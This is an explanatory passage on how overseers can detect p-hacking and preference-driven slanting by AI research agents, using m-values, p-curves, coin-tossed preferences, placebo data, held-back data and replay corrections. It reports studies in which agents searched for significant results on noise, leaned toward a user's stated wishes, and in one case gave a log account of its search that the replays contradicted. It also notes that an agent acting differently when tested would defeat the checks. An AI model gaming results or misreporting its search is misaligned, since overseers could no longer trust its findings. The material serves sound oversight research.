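The human teams' rate of 40% should be compared with a different benchmark, because keeping only significant results removes the middle of the distribution. Of the agents' significant analyses, 16.7% had an m-value below 0.05, and the human rate was 2.4 times that. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting by the human teams.

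Their figures also fit other explanations. Any result with an m-value below 0.05 had a Z-statistic below −5.3 or above 2.9, and was therefore significant. If 13.5% of all human analyses had m-values that low, and these made up 40% of the significant ones, then about 34% of human analyses were significant, compared with 30% for the agents by the same calculation. Teams that mainly selected for significance should have exceeded the agents' rate by more than that. The human results stood out because the significant ones were so extreme, which a difference in methods could explain. About 20% of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents never used. Each team also contributed 21 analyses on average, so a few teams with an unusual method could account for much of the excess.

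### Why one small m-value is weak evidence

Even with a perfect reference, 5% of honest reports will have an m-value below 0.05, because the most extreme 5% of analyses have to belong to somebody. Selection raises that rate, but not always by much. Suppose an agent tries *k* analyses drawn at random from the reference and reports the highest result. The chance that this result is in the top 2.5% of the reference, and so has an m-value below 0.05, is

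$$1 - 0.975^{k}$$

An agent that reports the highest of 20 results has about a 40% chance of getting a small m-value. If 100 of 1,000 studies come from such agents, about 40 of them will be flagged for a small m-value, along with 45 of the 900 honest studies. More than half of the flagged studies are then honest, and 60 slanted studies are missed. An agent that reports the higher of two results is no more likely to be flagged than an honest agent.

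A small m-value is less suspicious if the agent locked its analysis before it had access to the outcomes, and more suspicious if the log shows that the agent switched measures after a disappointing estimate.

A locked plan can still be slanted, because an agent may be able to guess how an analysis will come out. Miao and colleagues trained a program to predict whether an immigration estimate would be positive from only a description of the analysis. Given one analysis with a positive estimate and one with a negative estimate, it ranked the positive one higher 92% of the time. They had trained it on thousands of results from the same data, including near-duplicates of the ones it was predicting, so an agent without that training would do worse. But anyone who knows that stock measures of immigration tend to give negative estimates could choose one for that reason.

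### Biases in the reference distribution

The m-value depends on who or what produced the reference. In the immigration experiment, 71% of the agents' estimates were negative, so a human analysis with a Z-statistic of 3 counted as extreme, but one with −5 did not. The materials given to the agents may have made negative estimates more common. Their data file contained four measures of immigrant stock and only two of flow, and the agents were told to estimate the effect of an increase in the immigrant share of the population, which is a stock. With more flow measures in the file, the center of the reference would probably have been higher.

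The reference probably includes many analyses that few researchers would choose to report, because the agents had to vary their methods widely and two-thirds of them had a persona with a strong belief. This makes a selected result harder to spot, since an extreme reported result will resemble more of the results in the reference.

An operator could exploit this. Suppose the operator of the tutoring agent adds 100 analyses by enthusiastic agents to the original 200, and ten of the new ones match or exceed the reported gain. Then 14 of the 300 analyses do so, and the m-value rises from 0.04 to 0.09, although the data and the report are the same. Someone other than the operator should choose the personas and the number of runs before anyone compares the reported result with the reference.

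Rebuilding the reference with a second model is a useful check. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt theirs with Codex and GPT-5.4, the human analyses stayed in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.93), and the two references agreed on 93% of the classifications at the 0.05 threshold. The other 7% is about 63 analyses, which is a lot compared with the 121 that the original reference flagged. An overseer should expect some individual flags to change with the model, even if the overall results don't.

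Two models can also agree because they tend to make the same choices, such as which software package to use. The economist Scott Cunningham ran the same statistical method with identical settings on the same data in six packages. The estimates ranged from 0 to 2.38 because the packages handled adjustment variables differently, according to Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape*, a digest of his newsletter. If every agent uses the same package, that package's answer will be at the center of the reference. A researcher who uses a better package could then get a small m-value for a more accurate result.

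For the same reason, the label "robust signal" can mislead. If every analysis uses the same unfair comparison group, a wrong result can have a large m-value. If most analyses in the reference use noisy outcome measures, the best analysis may fall in the upper tail and look suspicious.

*Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, raises this problem for multiverse analysis in general: "What exactly do I conclude on the basis of this glorified robustness analysis?" An m-value measures only how unusual the result is among the analyses that these agents produced with these instructions.

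### Patterns in a series of p-values

An overseer who receives many studies from one agent can look for patterns that a single study can't show. The established tests use p-values, so the overseer can run them without the raw data.

If a program has no effect, the p-values from single planned tests spread evenly between 0 and 1, so as many fall between 0.04 and 0.05 as below 0.01. If it has a real effect, very small p-values are much more common. A p-curve shows the distribution of the significant p-values in a set of studies. Uri Simonsohn, one of its developers, explains on the blog Data Colada that the p-curve helps rule out selective reporting as the sole explanation for a set of significant results.

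Bunching tests, which economists also used to judge preregistration, look for a surplus of p-values just below 0.05. Such a surplus can arise when researchers who get 0.06 try another analysis, get 0.04 and stop. Journals could also create it by preferring significant results, but Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, in *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, found substantial bunching in economics manuscripts at first submission, and peer review had little overall effect on it. Bunching tests can therefore tell us something about an agent's reports even if they were never submitted to a journal.

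Whether p-hacking leaves a surplus of p-values just below 0.05 depends on how far each change to the analysis moves the p-value. Dropping a few outliers usually moves it only slightly, so a researcher who repeats such small changes tends to stop just below 0.05. Switching to an unrelated outcome can move it from 0.70 to 0.02 in one step. Data Colada calls these slow and fast p-hacking, and gives an example in which both raise the false-positive rate from 5% to about 30%, but only slow p-hacking produces the surplus.

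AI agents can search in a third way, by running 100 analyses and reporting the best one. This takes an agent little effort, whereas a person saves effort by stopping at the first significant result. The table shows where the significant p-values would fall in four idealized cases, assuming independent tests.

| Source of the significant results | Below 0.01 | Between 0.04 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
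| Real effect, one test with 80% power | 74% | 3% |
| No effect, one test | 20% | 20% |
| No effect, first significant result among unrelated outcomes | 20% | 20% |
| No effect, smallest p-value from 100 tests | 64% | 1% |

The last row looks much like the first. An agent that searches thoroughly enough could produce a series of false findings with a healthy p-curve and no bunching. The resemblance would be weaker in practice because analyses of the same data overlap, but an overseer still shouldn't treat a healthy p-curve as proof that an agent reported its results fairly.

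The choice of which p-values to analyze also matters. Most p-values in a literature are usually well below 0.05, so analyzing all of them makes p-hacking look minor. *Falsely Reassuring* (Simonsohn, 2015) argues that the test should include only the results that researchers wanted to be significant. For example, a report on tutoring might also show that family income predicts test scores, with a tiny p-value that nobody had reason to hack. Including that p-value would dilute the evidence from the headline result.

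Researchers can use a p-curve to estimate the average power of a series of studies. *How Bad is P-Curve Really and Why Should We Care?*, from Replication Index, reports an estimate of 25% for 825 studies of terror management, a psychological theory about how people respond to thoughts of death. At that power, a literature of nearly all successes must be missing many failures. But when studies differ widely in power, a p-curve can wrongly suggest high power and little p-hacking. If half of an agent's studies detect large real effects, their tiny p-values can hide the p-hacking in the other half.

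### The Social Catalyst Lab's papers

The best-known attempt to test a series of AI-written studies for p-hacking produced a false alarm. The studies came from Project APE, in which the Social Catalyst Lab in Zurich uses Claude Code to write economics papers about public policies. The agent picks the question, downloads public data and runs the analysis. A group of 11 models from seven providers ranks ideas, reviews papers and checks code, according to a summary of the lab's *Project APE*. The project also enters the papers in a tournament against published research.

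In a newsletter post that Digital Humanities Now lists as *Claude Code 35*, Cunningham analyzed all 651 papers the project had produced by March 2026. He found a spike in results with a t-statistic of 2. A t-statistic, like a Z-statistic, is an estimate divided by its standard error, and results become significant at about 1.96. The spike looked like evidence that the agents had been pushing results past this threshold.

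Three days later, after a question from a reader, Cunningham withdrew the claim. He had calculated the t-statistics from the rounded numbers printed in the papers. If a paper reports an estimate of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01, their ratio is exactly 2. But the unrounded estimate could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025, and the standard error anything from 0.005 to 0.015, so the true t-statistic could be anywhere from 1 to 5. Rounding therefore puts many different results at exactly 2, just above the threshold. Personal Learnings reports that when Cunningham dropped the exact 2s, his bunching ratio fell from 1.52 to 1.02, and a ratio near 1 indicates no surplus.

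The same problem has affected research on human economists. When Kranz and Pütz (2022) reexamined an earlier study of p-hacking in economics journals and adjusted for rounding, the evidence of p-hacking disappeared for one common type of study, which compares changes over time between affected and unaffected groups. An overseer with an agent's output files can avoid the problem by using the unrounded numbers.

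The corrected result doesn't completely clear the APE agents. Dropping every value of exactly 2 also removes some genuine results from just above the threshold and none from just below it, so the procedure can hide a small surplus just above the threshold. It also can't detect fast p-hacking or an agent that reports the best of many analyses.

Another of Cunningham's experiments shows how results can be slanted without p-values bunching just below 0.05. He gave 300 Claude agents data on the minimum wage and nudged some of them toward finding job losses. According to Personal Learnings, the nudged agents more often switched to an older regression method, lengthened the study period to include federal increases, or measured the size of a wage rise instead of whether there had been one. These choices changed the quantity the agents were estimating. The session logs also showed agents abandoning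 analyses that contradicted the nudge.

The APE papers also have similarities that can't be detected from their p-values. Cunningham observes in Scott's Mixtape that the agents often use the same research design and, within it, the same estimation method. If that method is biased for some kinds of policy, the whole series could share the error.

### Tossing a coin for the preferred answer

An overseer who controls the prompts can test directly whether an agent's conclusions follow its user's wishes. Before each study in a series, the overseer tosses a coin to decide which answer the prompt will present as preferred. If it lands heads, the overseer writes that the district hopes tutoring raises scores, and if tails, that the district hopes to show tutoring lowers them so that it can end the program. The overseer then counts how often the studies that find an effect in either direction agree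 with the stated preference.

If the agent ignores the preference in the prompt, the expected rate of agreement between its results and that preference is 50%, whatever the truth is. Suppose 80% of the programs in the series raise scores and the agent always gets the direction right. Its results will agree with the preference 80% of the time in the half of the studies where the preference is for a gain, and 20% of the time in the half where it is for a loss, which averages to 50%. The overseer therefore needs neither the correct answers nor a reference distribution. The studies can share data, because a separate coin toss sets the preference for each one.

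A small tendency to please takes many studies to detect. For an 80% chance of telling 60% agreement from 50%, with the usual 0.05 threshold, the number of studies is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.6 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 194$$

An agreement rate of 60% may sound harmless, but it is what an overseer would see if the preference alone decided the answer in one study out of five and had no influence on the rest (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6). The same reasoning gives the other rows of this table:

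| Agreement with the preference | Studies decided by the preference | Studies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 783 |
| 60% | 20% | 194 |
| 70% | 40% | 47 |

These numbers include only studies with a directional result. If 30% of studies are inconclusive, the overseer needs about 277 studies to get 194 directional results. Running that many would be impractical with human researchers, but at the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, 277 runs would cost about $465.

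The overseer has to fix the number of studies before the test begins, since stopping when the count looks striking would itself be p-hacking. Whoever records the direction of each result shouldn't know how the coin landed. The agent shouldn't be able to tell that it is in a test, so the preference should appear in the kind of passing remark a real user would make. Scoring the main estimate and the written verdict separately also helps, since a prompt can shift one without the other.

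Stating a false preference in a prompt could slant a study that someone plans to use, so it is safer to run the test on a separate series of similar questions and leave any preference out of the prompts for real studies.

The count can miss a bias that changes the size of an effect but not its direction. If tutoring raises scores by one point and the agent reports three points whenever the user hopes for a gain, the reported direction is the same whatever the user hopes for. Comparing the average estimate after heads with the average after tails would reveal the difference.

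Neither comparison can detect a preference that the agent has regardless of the prompt, because the preference's effect is the same after heads and after tails.

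## Running the agent again on held-back, scrambled or resampled data

Changing the data can often reveal a habit that an agent has under every prompt, such as reporting whatever comes out significant, which changing the prompt can't do. An overseer who has both the data and the agent can use three methods. The first, which takes the least compute, is to run the agent's finished code on records the agent has never seen. The second is to run the agent a few dozen times on data with no effect, which will show how often it finds one anyway. The third, which takes the most compute, is to rerun the agent hundreds of times on parts of the original data and use its choices to correct the reported p-value.

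### Held-back data

Before the study starts, the data holder randomly splits the records into two parts. The agent explores one part freely and submits code for a single analysis, which the data holder runs once on the other part. A program that doesn't help students has only the usual 5% chance of passing the significance test, the same as it would with new students, no matter how long the agent searched the first part.

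The split has to keep related records together, so the data holder should assign whole classes or schools to one part or the other. If half of each class goes into each part, an unusually good teacher will raise scores in both, and the second part will seem to confirm a gain that had nothing to do with tutoring.

Splitting the data reduces statistical power. If a planned test on all the students would have an 80% chance of detecting the true gain, using half the students makes the standard error √2 times as large and lowers that chance to about 51%. Preregistration avoids this loss, so it is the simpler remedy whenever someone can specify the analysis in advance.

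If the agent submits several findings, the threshold must be stricter. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) evaluates systems that generate many hypotheses and counts a hypothesis as valid only if it is significant on held-out data after correcting for multiple tests.

A held-back set loses its value if the agent can consult it and then revise the analysis. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) reports a simulation of 20,000 records with 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label, so no rule could predict the label more than 50% of the time. Half the records formed the held-back set. The simulated analyst kept only attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined 500 of them into one rule. The rule appeared to be right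 more than 63% of the time on the held-back set, because the analyst had used those records to choose the attributes.

Their remedy is a program that controls the analyst's access to the held-back records. The analyst asks about a quantity, such as the accuracy of a rule, and the program compares its values in the two parts of the data. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, the program returns the value from the analyst's own part, which reveals almost nothing about the held-back records. If they differ by more, it returns the held-back value with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the simulation, this prevented the false accuracy, and when 20 of the attributes actually predicted the label, the analyst could still find a good rule.

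The mathematical guarantee requires far more data than most studies have. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) gives the worst-case bias after *k* queries to *n* held-back records as about √(*k*/*n*) for an ordinary held-back set and *k*<sup>1/4</sup>/√*n* with noise. For 100 queries and 10,000 records, these come to 0.10 and 0.03, but both expressions omit large constants. By Dwork's formula, answering 100 queries to within 0.1, with a budget of ten and 95% confidence, would take about 14 million held-back records. The simulation worked with looser settings than the proof requires. Reuse also tends to do less damage in practice than in the worst case, as *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) notes.

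A school district with a few thousand students could instead answer only "yes" or "no", as *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes. Three such answers have only 2<sup>3</sup>, or eight, possible combinations, so the agent can arrive at no more than eight different final tests based on them. If the district runs the final test at a threshold of 0.05/8, or about 0.006, the chance of a false positive stays below 5% however the agent used the answers.

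### Placebo data

The overseer makes placebo data for the tutoring study by shuffling the column that records who received the offer and leaving everything else unchanged. The overseer then gives the agent several such datasets with the original prompt and counts how often it reports a significant effect.

An agent that ran one planned test at the 5% significance level would report a positive finding in about one of 20 scrambled datasets. It would report four or more only about 1.6% of the time, so four positive findings in 20 are good evidence that the agent searched through several analyses.

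With more runs, the overseer can also judge the original result. Suppose the agent reported p = 0.01 on the real data, and 12 of 100 placebo runs gave p ≤ 0.01. Counting the real run, the chance of such a result without any effect is about 13/101, or 0.13. This figure accounts for the whole search, including analyses that the agent would have tried only on other data. It is valid only if the district assigned the offers at random and the shuffle follows the same procedure. For instance, if the district drew lots within each school, the shuffle must also be within schools.

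Gunsilius and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind. They simulated 100 trials of an employment program with 2,000 participants, nine outcomes measured at two follow-ups, and no effects. In the prompt, they told the agents that the team needed one "compelling, defensible finding", invited them to compare outcomes and groups, and asked them to discuss the exploratory nature of the finding. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of its usable reports, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%. GPT-6-Luna also reported significant results on 99 of 102 datasets drawn from three published experiments, with the treatment shuffled or invented.

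Agents do much better when given a plain question. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2-Codex 11 public datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and told it to base its answer on statistical significance. It answered 100 times on the real data and 100 times on shuffled data, using a scale from 0 (a strong "no") to 100 (a strong "yes"). On shuffled data, its average answer was between 7 and 32 for every dataset. When it did report a strong effect in noise, it had either misinterpreted statistical significance or run several tests and relied on the one with the smallest p-value.

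Rewolinski and colleagues used two criteria to decide whether a "yes" was trustworthy. The average answer on real data had to be significantly above 50, and the answers on real and shuffled data could overlap by no more than 20%. Six of the 11 datasets failed at least one criterion. For five of them, the average answer on real data was a "no". For the sixth, the question was whether schools with fewer students per teacher do better. The answers averaged 56, but the overlap was 28%. A dataset on mortgage approvals passed with a lower average of 53 and an overlap of 10%.

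Yet every dataset, including the six that failed, produced a "yes" in at least one run. An overseer who saw only one report could therefore have received a confident "yes" to any of the questions. Five to ten runs were enough to classify eight of the datasets reliably, but the schools dataset needed more than 50. Asking an agent how stable a conclusion was didn't help much. A second copy of Codex reviewed each analysis and estimated how many of 100 reruns would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated with the actual share at only 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

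The contrast between the two studies is a reason to keep the original prompt in a placebo test. Instructions can bias how an agent interprets noise. In the study by Miao and colleagues, opposing personas led agents to opposite conclusions on shuffled data. The placebo data should also look ordinary. Rewolinski and colleagues shuffled every column separately, which destroys even obvious relationships, such as the one between last year's and this year's scores. An agent might notice this and become more cautious than usual.

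### Replaying the agent's choice

A placebo test measures how often an agent finds something in noise. Gunsilius and colleagues developed a method that examines one reported analysis and estimates whether the agent would still have chosen it had its result looked worse. It has five steps:

1. The agent finishes its study and saves the code for the analysis it reports.
2. The overseer draws many random subsamples of the data, each perhaps a tenth of the full size, and runs the saved code on each.
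3. The overseer sorts the subsamples into those where the code gives a p-value at least as small as the reported one, and the rest.
4. Fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt, analyze subsamples from both groups from the beginning.
5. Each copy states the statistical model and null hypothesis it chose, and then whether they match the original ones.

If the agent ignores results when it chooses an analysis, it will pick the original one equally often in both groups. If it picks the analysis more often where the p-value is small, the reported p-value is too low. The corrected p-value is

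$$H = \frac{u\,a_1}{u\,a_1 + (1-u)\,a_0}$$

Here *u* is the reported p-value, *a*<sub>1</sub> is the share of replays on the favorable subsamples in which the agent chooses the same analysis, and *a*<sub>0</sub> is the corresponding share for the other subsamples.

Suppose the tutoring agent reported p = 0.03, and the replays chose the same analysis 60% of the time on favorable subsamples and 25% of the time on the rest. Now imagine 10,000 districts where tutoring has no effect. The analysis would give a p-value of 0.03 or less in 300 of them, and the agent would report it in 60% of those, or 180. It would also report it in 25% of the other 9,700, or 2,425. So among the 2,605 districts where the agent reports this analysis, 180 have a p-value of 0.03 or less:

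$$H = \frac{0.03 \times 0.60}{0.03 \times 0.60 + 0.97 \times 0.25} \approx 0.069$$

The result is no longer significant at the 0.05 level. The selection multiplier is how many times as likely the agent is to choose an analysis when it looks favorable as it is overall. Here it is 0.069/0.03, or about 2.3.

Replays are slow because the agent must choose an analysis each time, which in some experiments took up to 157,000 times as long as running it. The overseer can therefore sort thousands of subsamples quickly before running any replays. Gunsilius and colleagues also used a small pilot to decide how many replays each group needed, which cut the total by a factor of three to five. They still used between 240 and 3,000 replays per result, which would cost about $400 to $5,000 at the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid.

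The replays must also look like ordinary studies. In early experiments, agents noticed that the sample size in the codebook didn't match the data and spent time trying to reconcile them, so the researchers changed the codebook to match each subsample. They drew each subsample without repeating any record, because duplicates could also change an agent's behavior.

### False positives and missed effects

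Gunsilius and colleagues count a corrected result as significant only if the upper 95% confidence bound on the corrected p-value is below 0.05, which allows for the limited number of replays. This lowered Luna's false-positive rate from 98% to 5.1% (five of 99 datasets) on the simulated trials with no effects, and from 97% to 5.9% on the published experiments with shuffled or invented treatments. They tested the correction on these data only with Luna, so its performance with the other three agents is less certain.

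The multipliers were very large, with a median of 19 in the simulated trials. In those trials, replays chose the original analysis on 10.1% of favorable subsamples and 0.31% of the others. For 19 of the 99 analyses, no replay made the same choice, in which case the method treats the result as not significant. Some of the drop in false positives therefore came from a lack of matches.

A test could achieve a low false-positive rate by rejecting nearly everything, so the method also has to detect real effects. The researchers added a true gain in employment to new simulated trials:

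| True gain in employment | Test planned in advance | Agent's own p-value | Replay test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 percentage points | 79% | 100% | 49% |
| 9.6 percentage points | 99% | 100% | 88% |

The figures are the share of trials with a significant result. The agent's perfect score is misleading, because in 12 of the 99 trials with the smaller gain it chose an outcome that the program did not affect. Letting the agent search made the smaller gain much harder to detect. The replay test missed it in about half of the trials, while a planned test would have missed it in about a fifth.

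In another check, the researchers told Luna to report a named regression if it was negative and significant, and otherwise to report the most negative alternative on a menu. Because they knew the rule, they could calculate the exact corrected p-value, which was 0.350. The estimate was 0.366.

### Minimum wages and immigration

Gunsilius and colleagues then applied the method to a well-known economics dataset, a 1992 survey of 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. New Jersey had raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05. They prompted Luna for the "most statistically compelling finding" among defensible analyses, and it reported that the rise had increased employment by about three workers per restaurant (p = 0.025).

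In 3,000 replays on subsamples of 150 restaurants, Luna chose the same analysis 12.6% of the time when it looked favorable and 7.2% of the time when it didn't. The multiplier was 1.72. The corrected p-value was 0.043, with an upper bound of 0.052, so the result narrowly failed the test.

Most of the selection came from how the agents measured employment and whether they adjusted for the restaurant chain. They chose each option at least twice as often when it gave the smallest p-value. Two other AI models reviewed the replays and judged 99.5% of the analyses methodologically sound, so a reviewer who looked only for errors would have missed the selection.

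Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved very differently on the same task. It chose its original analysis in 90% of replays in both groups, so its multiplier was 1.00. In 97% of replays, it declined to lead with the most compelling result. It named the famous study behind the data in 19% of sessions, but disguising the data hardly changed the multiplier. However, it reported false positives in 74% of the simulated trials, so passing on one task doesn't show that an agent will behave well on another.

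The immigration study used survey data from 154,921 respondents in 46 countries, which Miao and colleagues had also analyzed. In the prompt, a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank wanted the most compelling finding for a policy discussion. Luna tested six measures of support for welfare. All six estimates were negative, and Luna reported the one on help for the unemployed because it was the most clearly negative. On a 100-point scale, support for this help was 4.6 points lower where the immigrant share was ten percentage points higher (p = 0.012).

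Luna described its search in its log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", but the replays contradict this. Luna chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favorable subsamples and 32 of 500 others, which gives a multiplier of 2.42. The corrected p-value was 0.030 and its upper bound was below 0.05, so the finding remained significant after correction.

The political framing made little difference. Luna led with the same analysis in 13 of 20 full-data runs with the pro-immigration prompt and 11 of 20 with an anti-immigration version. The finding's m-value was 0.23, too large to reveal the selection that the replays detected.

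Gunsilius and colleagues also repeated Miao and colleagues' persona experiment on a corrected version of the data. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the opposing personas again reached opposing conclusions, and their average Z-statistics differed by 4.5. With Sonnet 5.5 and Luna, the gap nearly disappeared, even though these models had to do the same long search. This suggests that a stated belief sways newer models less, which may be the main reason the 2026 persona experiments on immigration disagreed. The newer models still select heavily when the prompt asks for a compelling finding.

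### The agents' own corrections

Agents often correct for multiple tests without being told to. The table shows what the four agents did in the simulated trials, where every significant finding was false.

| Agent | Reports with a significant main finding | Of those, corrected it somewhere in the report | Of those, gave the corrected p-value in the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 58% | 7% |
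| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 100% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 100% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 96% | 10% |

The openings usually gave only the uncorrected figure. However, more than half of the Claude models' openings included a warning that the finding failed a correction or could be due to chance, compared with 1% of Luna's and 18% of Sol's.

Even a prominent correction would have been unreliable, because the agents count only the tests they ran. In the minimum-wage study, Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, but on subsamples of the same data it counted from 6 to 194. A valid correction would have to count every analysis the agent might have reported on other data. The replays produced 129 different analyses, and correcting for all of them would raise the p-value to 1. The replay method gave 0.053, because it adjusts only for how much the choice of this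 analysis depended on its result.

The agents' corrections also discarded real effects. In 49 simulated trials with a true effect, Sol reported the same analysis each time, and 30 findings remained significant after its own corrections. When the researchers instead compared each p-value with those from 51 trials without an effect in which Sol had reported that same analysis, 39 findings remained significant.

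### What the replay method assumes

The method relies on the agent to describe its analysis truthfully and to recognize a match. Suppose that in the tutoring example, the agent wrongly reported a match in half the replays where it had chosen a different analysis. The apparent shares would rise from 60% and 25% to 80% and 62.5%, and the corrected p-value would fall from 0.069 to 0.038, so a result that should have failed would pass. In the minimum-wage study, a stronger model checked the matches, and an overseer should arrange a similar check.

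The prompt must also stay fixed and must not depend on the data. If a district official sees a disappointing result and tells the agent to try the program's quiz, replays that start with that instruction won't reproduce the official's choice. A check by Gunsilius and colleagues unintentionally shows how much this could hide. They told Luna to report a named regression whatever its result, and its multiplier was exactly 1.00, even though that regression had the most negative result of the 108 on the menu. Anyone who searched the menu first and then named the most negative regression in the prompt would get the same multiplier.

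The subsamples have to consist of independent units. For the tutoring study, that probably means drawing whole schools, and a district with only 12 schools would have too few to draw from. The immigration study drew 16 of the 46 countries at a time and kept all the respondents in each. The method doesn't yet cover data where the units depend on one another over time or space, such as daily stock prices.

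The agent also has to choose the same analysis often enough for matches to be counted. At the rate in the simulated trials, 400 replays on unfavorable subsamples would produce only about one match. Narrower questions usually make matches more frequent, but an agent asked to "find something interesting" could choose a different analysis every time.

Finally, the agent has to make its selections in a similar way at different sample sizes. Suppose an agent with data on 2,000 students drops mathematics because reading shows a gain three standard errors from zero. In a subsample of 200, the same gain would typically be about one standard error from zero, so the agent might never drop mathematics in the replays, and running more of them wouldn't help. The proof also requires each subsample to be a small share of the data. Subsamples were 10% of the data in the simulations but 35% to 37% in the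 immigration and minimum-wage studies, so the near-5% error rate may not apply to those two studies.

An agent that behaves differently when it is being tested would undermine all three tests.

### An agent that always makes the same biased choice

Suppose the tutoring agent always measures gains with the program's own quiz and always compares students who accepted tutoring with students who declined it. It makes these choices whether the result looks good or bad, so *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>0</sub> are both 1. The formula then gives *H* = *u*, and the multiplier is 1. The reported p-value needs no correction for selection, but the quiz and the unfair comparison still make the conclusion wrong.

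The other two tests would also miss the problem. The agent would find the gain again in the held-back half, because that half contains the same unfair comparison. Shuffling would remove the bias along with any real effect, so the agent would correctly find nothing in the placebo data.

A multiplier near 1 is evidence only that the agent didn't choose the analysis for its result. If the agent chooses the same analysis in nearly every replay, the overseer should examine that analysis directly, starting with its outcome measure and comparison group.

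## Testing the same question with independently designed experiments

A bias built into the design, such as measuring every gain with the tutoring program's own quiz, survives both replays and held-back data. The estimate from a study with design *j* has three parts:

$$\text{estimate}_j = \theta + b_j + e_j$$

Here *θ* is the true answer to the question, *b<sub>j</sub>* is the bias from the design's sample, measure and comparison, and *e<sub>j</sub>* is sampling error. Having more students take the quiz shrinks *e<sub>j</sub>*, but neither that nor reanalyzing their scores changes *b<sub>j</sub>*. To find out how much the design matters, the overseer needs new data from designs that the first agent did not choose.

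### Sixty-four designs for five hypotheses

In *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests* (2020), Landy, Jia and colleagues measured how much results vary between designs when nobody is trying to slant them. They collected five psychological hypotheses, each supported by one unpublished study, and asked other researchers to design new tests. They worded each question neutrally to avoid encouraging a particular answer, asking, for example, whether negotiators who open with an extreme offer are trusted more than, less than or as much as those who open with a moderate one.

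Fifteen teams, working separately, contributed 64 sets of materials, including the originals, with 12 or 13 for each hypothesis. Every design had to be a short online questionnaire. The researchers randomly assigned about 7,500 people to one version of each study, and later repeated the whole project with a similar number of new people. Because assignment was random, any differences in results beyond sampling error had to come from the designs.

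Different teams' materials produced significant effects in opposite directions for four of the five hypotheses in the first sample and for three in the second. Even the narrowest range of estimates for any hypothesis was −0.37 to 0.26 standard deviations.

| Hypothesis | Average effect, both samples | Spread between designs, first sample | Share of variance due to chance, first sample |
|---|---|---|---|
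| Most people say they have automatic prejudices | 0.00 | 0.53 | 1% |
| Extreme first offers reduce trust | 0.82 | 0.78 | 2% |
| People earn moral praise for working when they don't need the money | 0.29 | 0.30 | 6% |
| Opposition to doping depends more on a sport's own rules than on the law | 0.05 | 0.20 | 12% |
| People who judge by moral rules rather than outcomes are happier | 0.04 | 0.1 | 24% |

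The spread is the estimated standard deviation of the designs' true effects, after allowing for sampling error. The last row gives correlations, and the other rows are in standard deviations. For comparison, with the typical group size of 300, the standard error of a difference between two groups is about 0.08.

Only the hypotheses about extreme offers and needless work had convincing support across designs. Yet all five original results replicated with the original materials when the researchers combined both samples. An overseer who had checked each study by repeating it exactly would therefore have believed all five.

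In the prejudice study, for example, the questionnaire asked people whether they "sometimes" had prejudiced feelings they did not necessarily agree with. Landy and colleagues suspect that this hedged wording made it easy to agree. New participants given the same questionnaire also agreed, but other teams' questions did not produce the same result.

Poor designs might have caused much of the disagreement, so the researchers had independent scientists rate the materials. Removing the 18 lowest-rated sets barely changed the overall results. The differences between designs were also stable, with effects correlating at 0.92 across the two samples. No team consistently produced larger effects than the others.

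The researchers also showed the materials to 141 scientists and asked them to predict the results. Their average predictions correlated at 0.71 with the actual effects. Much of this accuracy came from knowing which hypotheses were likely to be true, but the scientists also did somewhat better than chance at predicting which designs for the same hypothesis would give larger effects. An agent with similar judgment could choose a favorable design without looking at any data. An overseer would then find nothing suspicious in its log and no departure from its preregistered plan.

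Five hypotheses are too few to show how often designs disagree in general. The restriction to brief questionnaires probably made the designs more alike, because longer experiments leave room for more choices. Recruiting teams through the organizers' own contacts probably had the same effect.

### Randomizing the details of one experiment

The teams' materials differed in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell which difference mattered. Baribault, Donkin and colleagues (2018), in *Metastudies for robust tests of theory*, instead randomly varied the details of a single experiment. They repeated a study reporting that a cue could influence people even when it appeared too briefly to notice. Participants moved a mouse to the center of a target and clicked. Just before the target appeared, a letter cued them to favor speed or accuracy. In some trials, strings of symbols flashed before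 and after the letter to hide it.

Six laboratories tested 346 people. Before each block of trials, the software drew new random values for the timing, colors, contrasts and symbols, so each block was a small experiment with its own design. There were up to 4,844 blocks. Participants also tried to identify the letter under the same settings, which showed whether they could see it.

The hidden letter changed participants' accuracy by 3.4 millimeters on average, but the effect had a standard deviation of 6.5 millimeters across the small experiments. The effect varied most with timing and hardly at all with colors or symbols. The letter made a difference only under settings where people could identify it at least 68% of the time. When they couldn't see it, the data favored no effect. A researcher who used a single, slightly longer flash and assumed nobody could see the letter would have wrongly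 reported that unseen cues had an effect.

An overseer can use this method to find the feature responsible for a disputed result. But somebody has to list the features first, and Baribault and colleagues note that a team can rarely think of all the ones that matter. The small experiments also all used the same basic task, so a bias in that task would have affected every one of them. Separate teams are more likely to use different tasks.

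### The case for adversarial experiments

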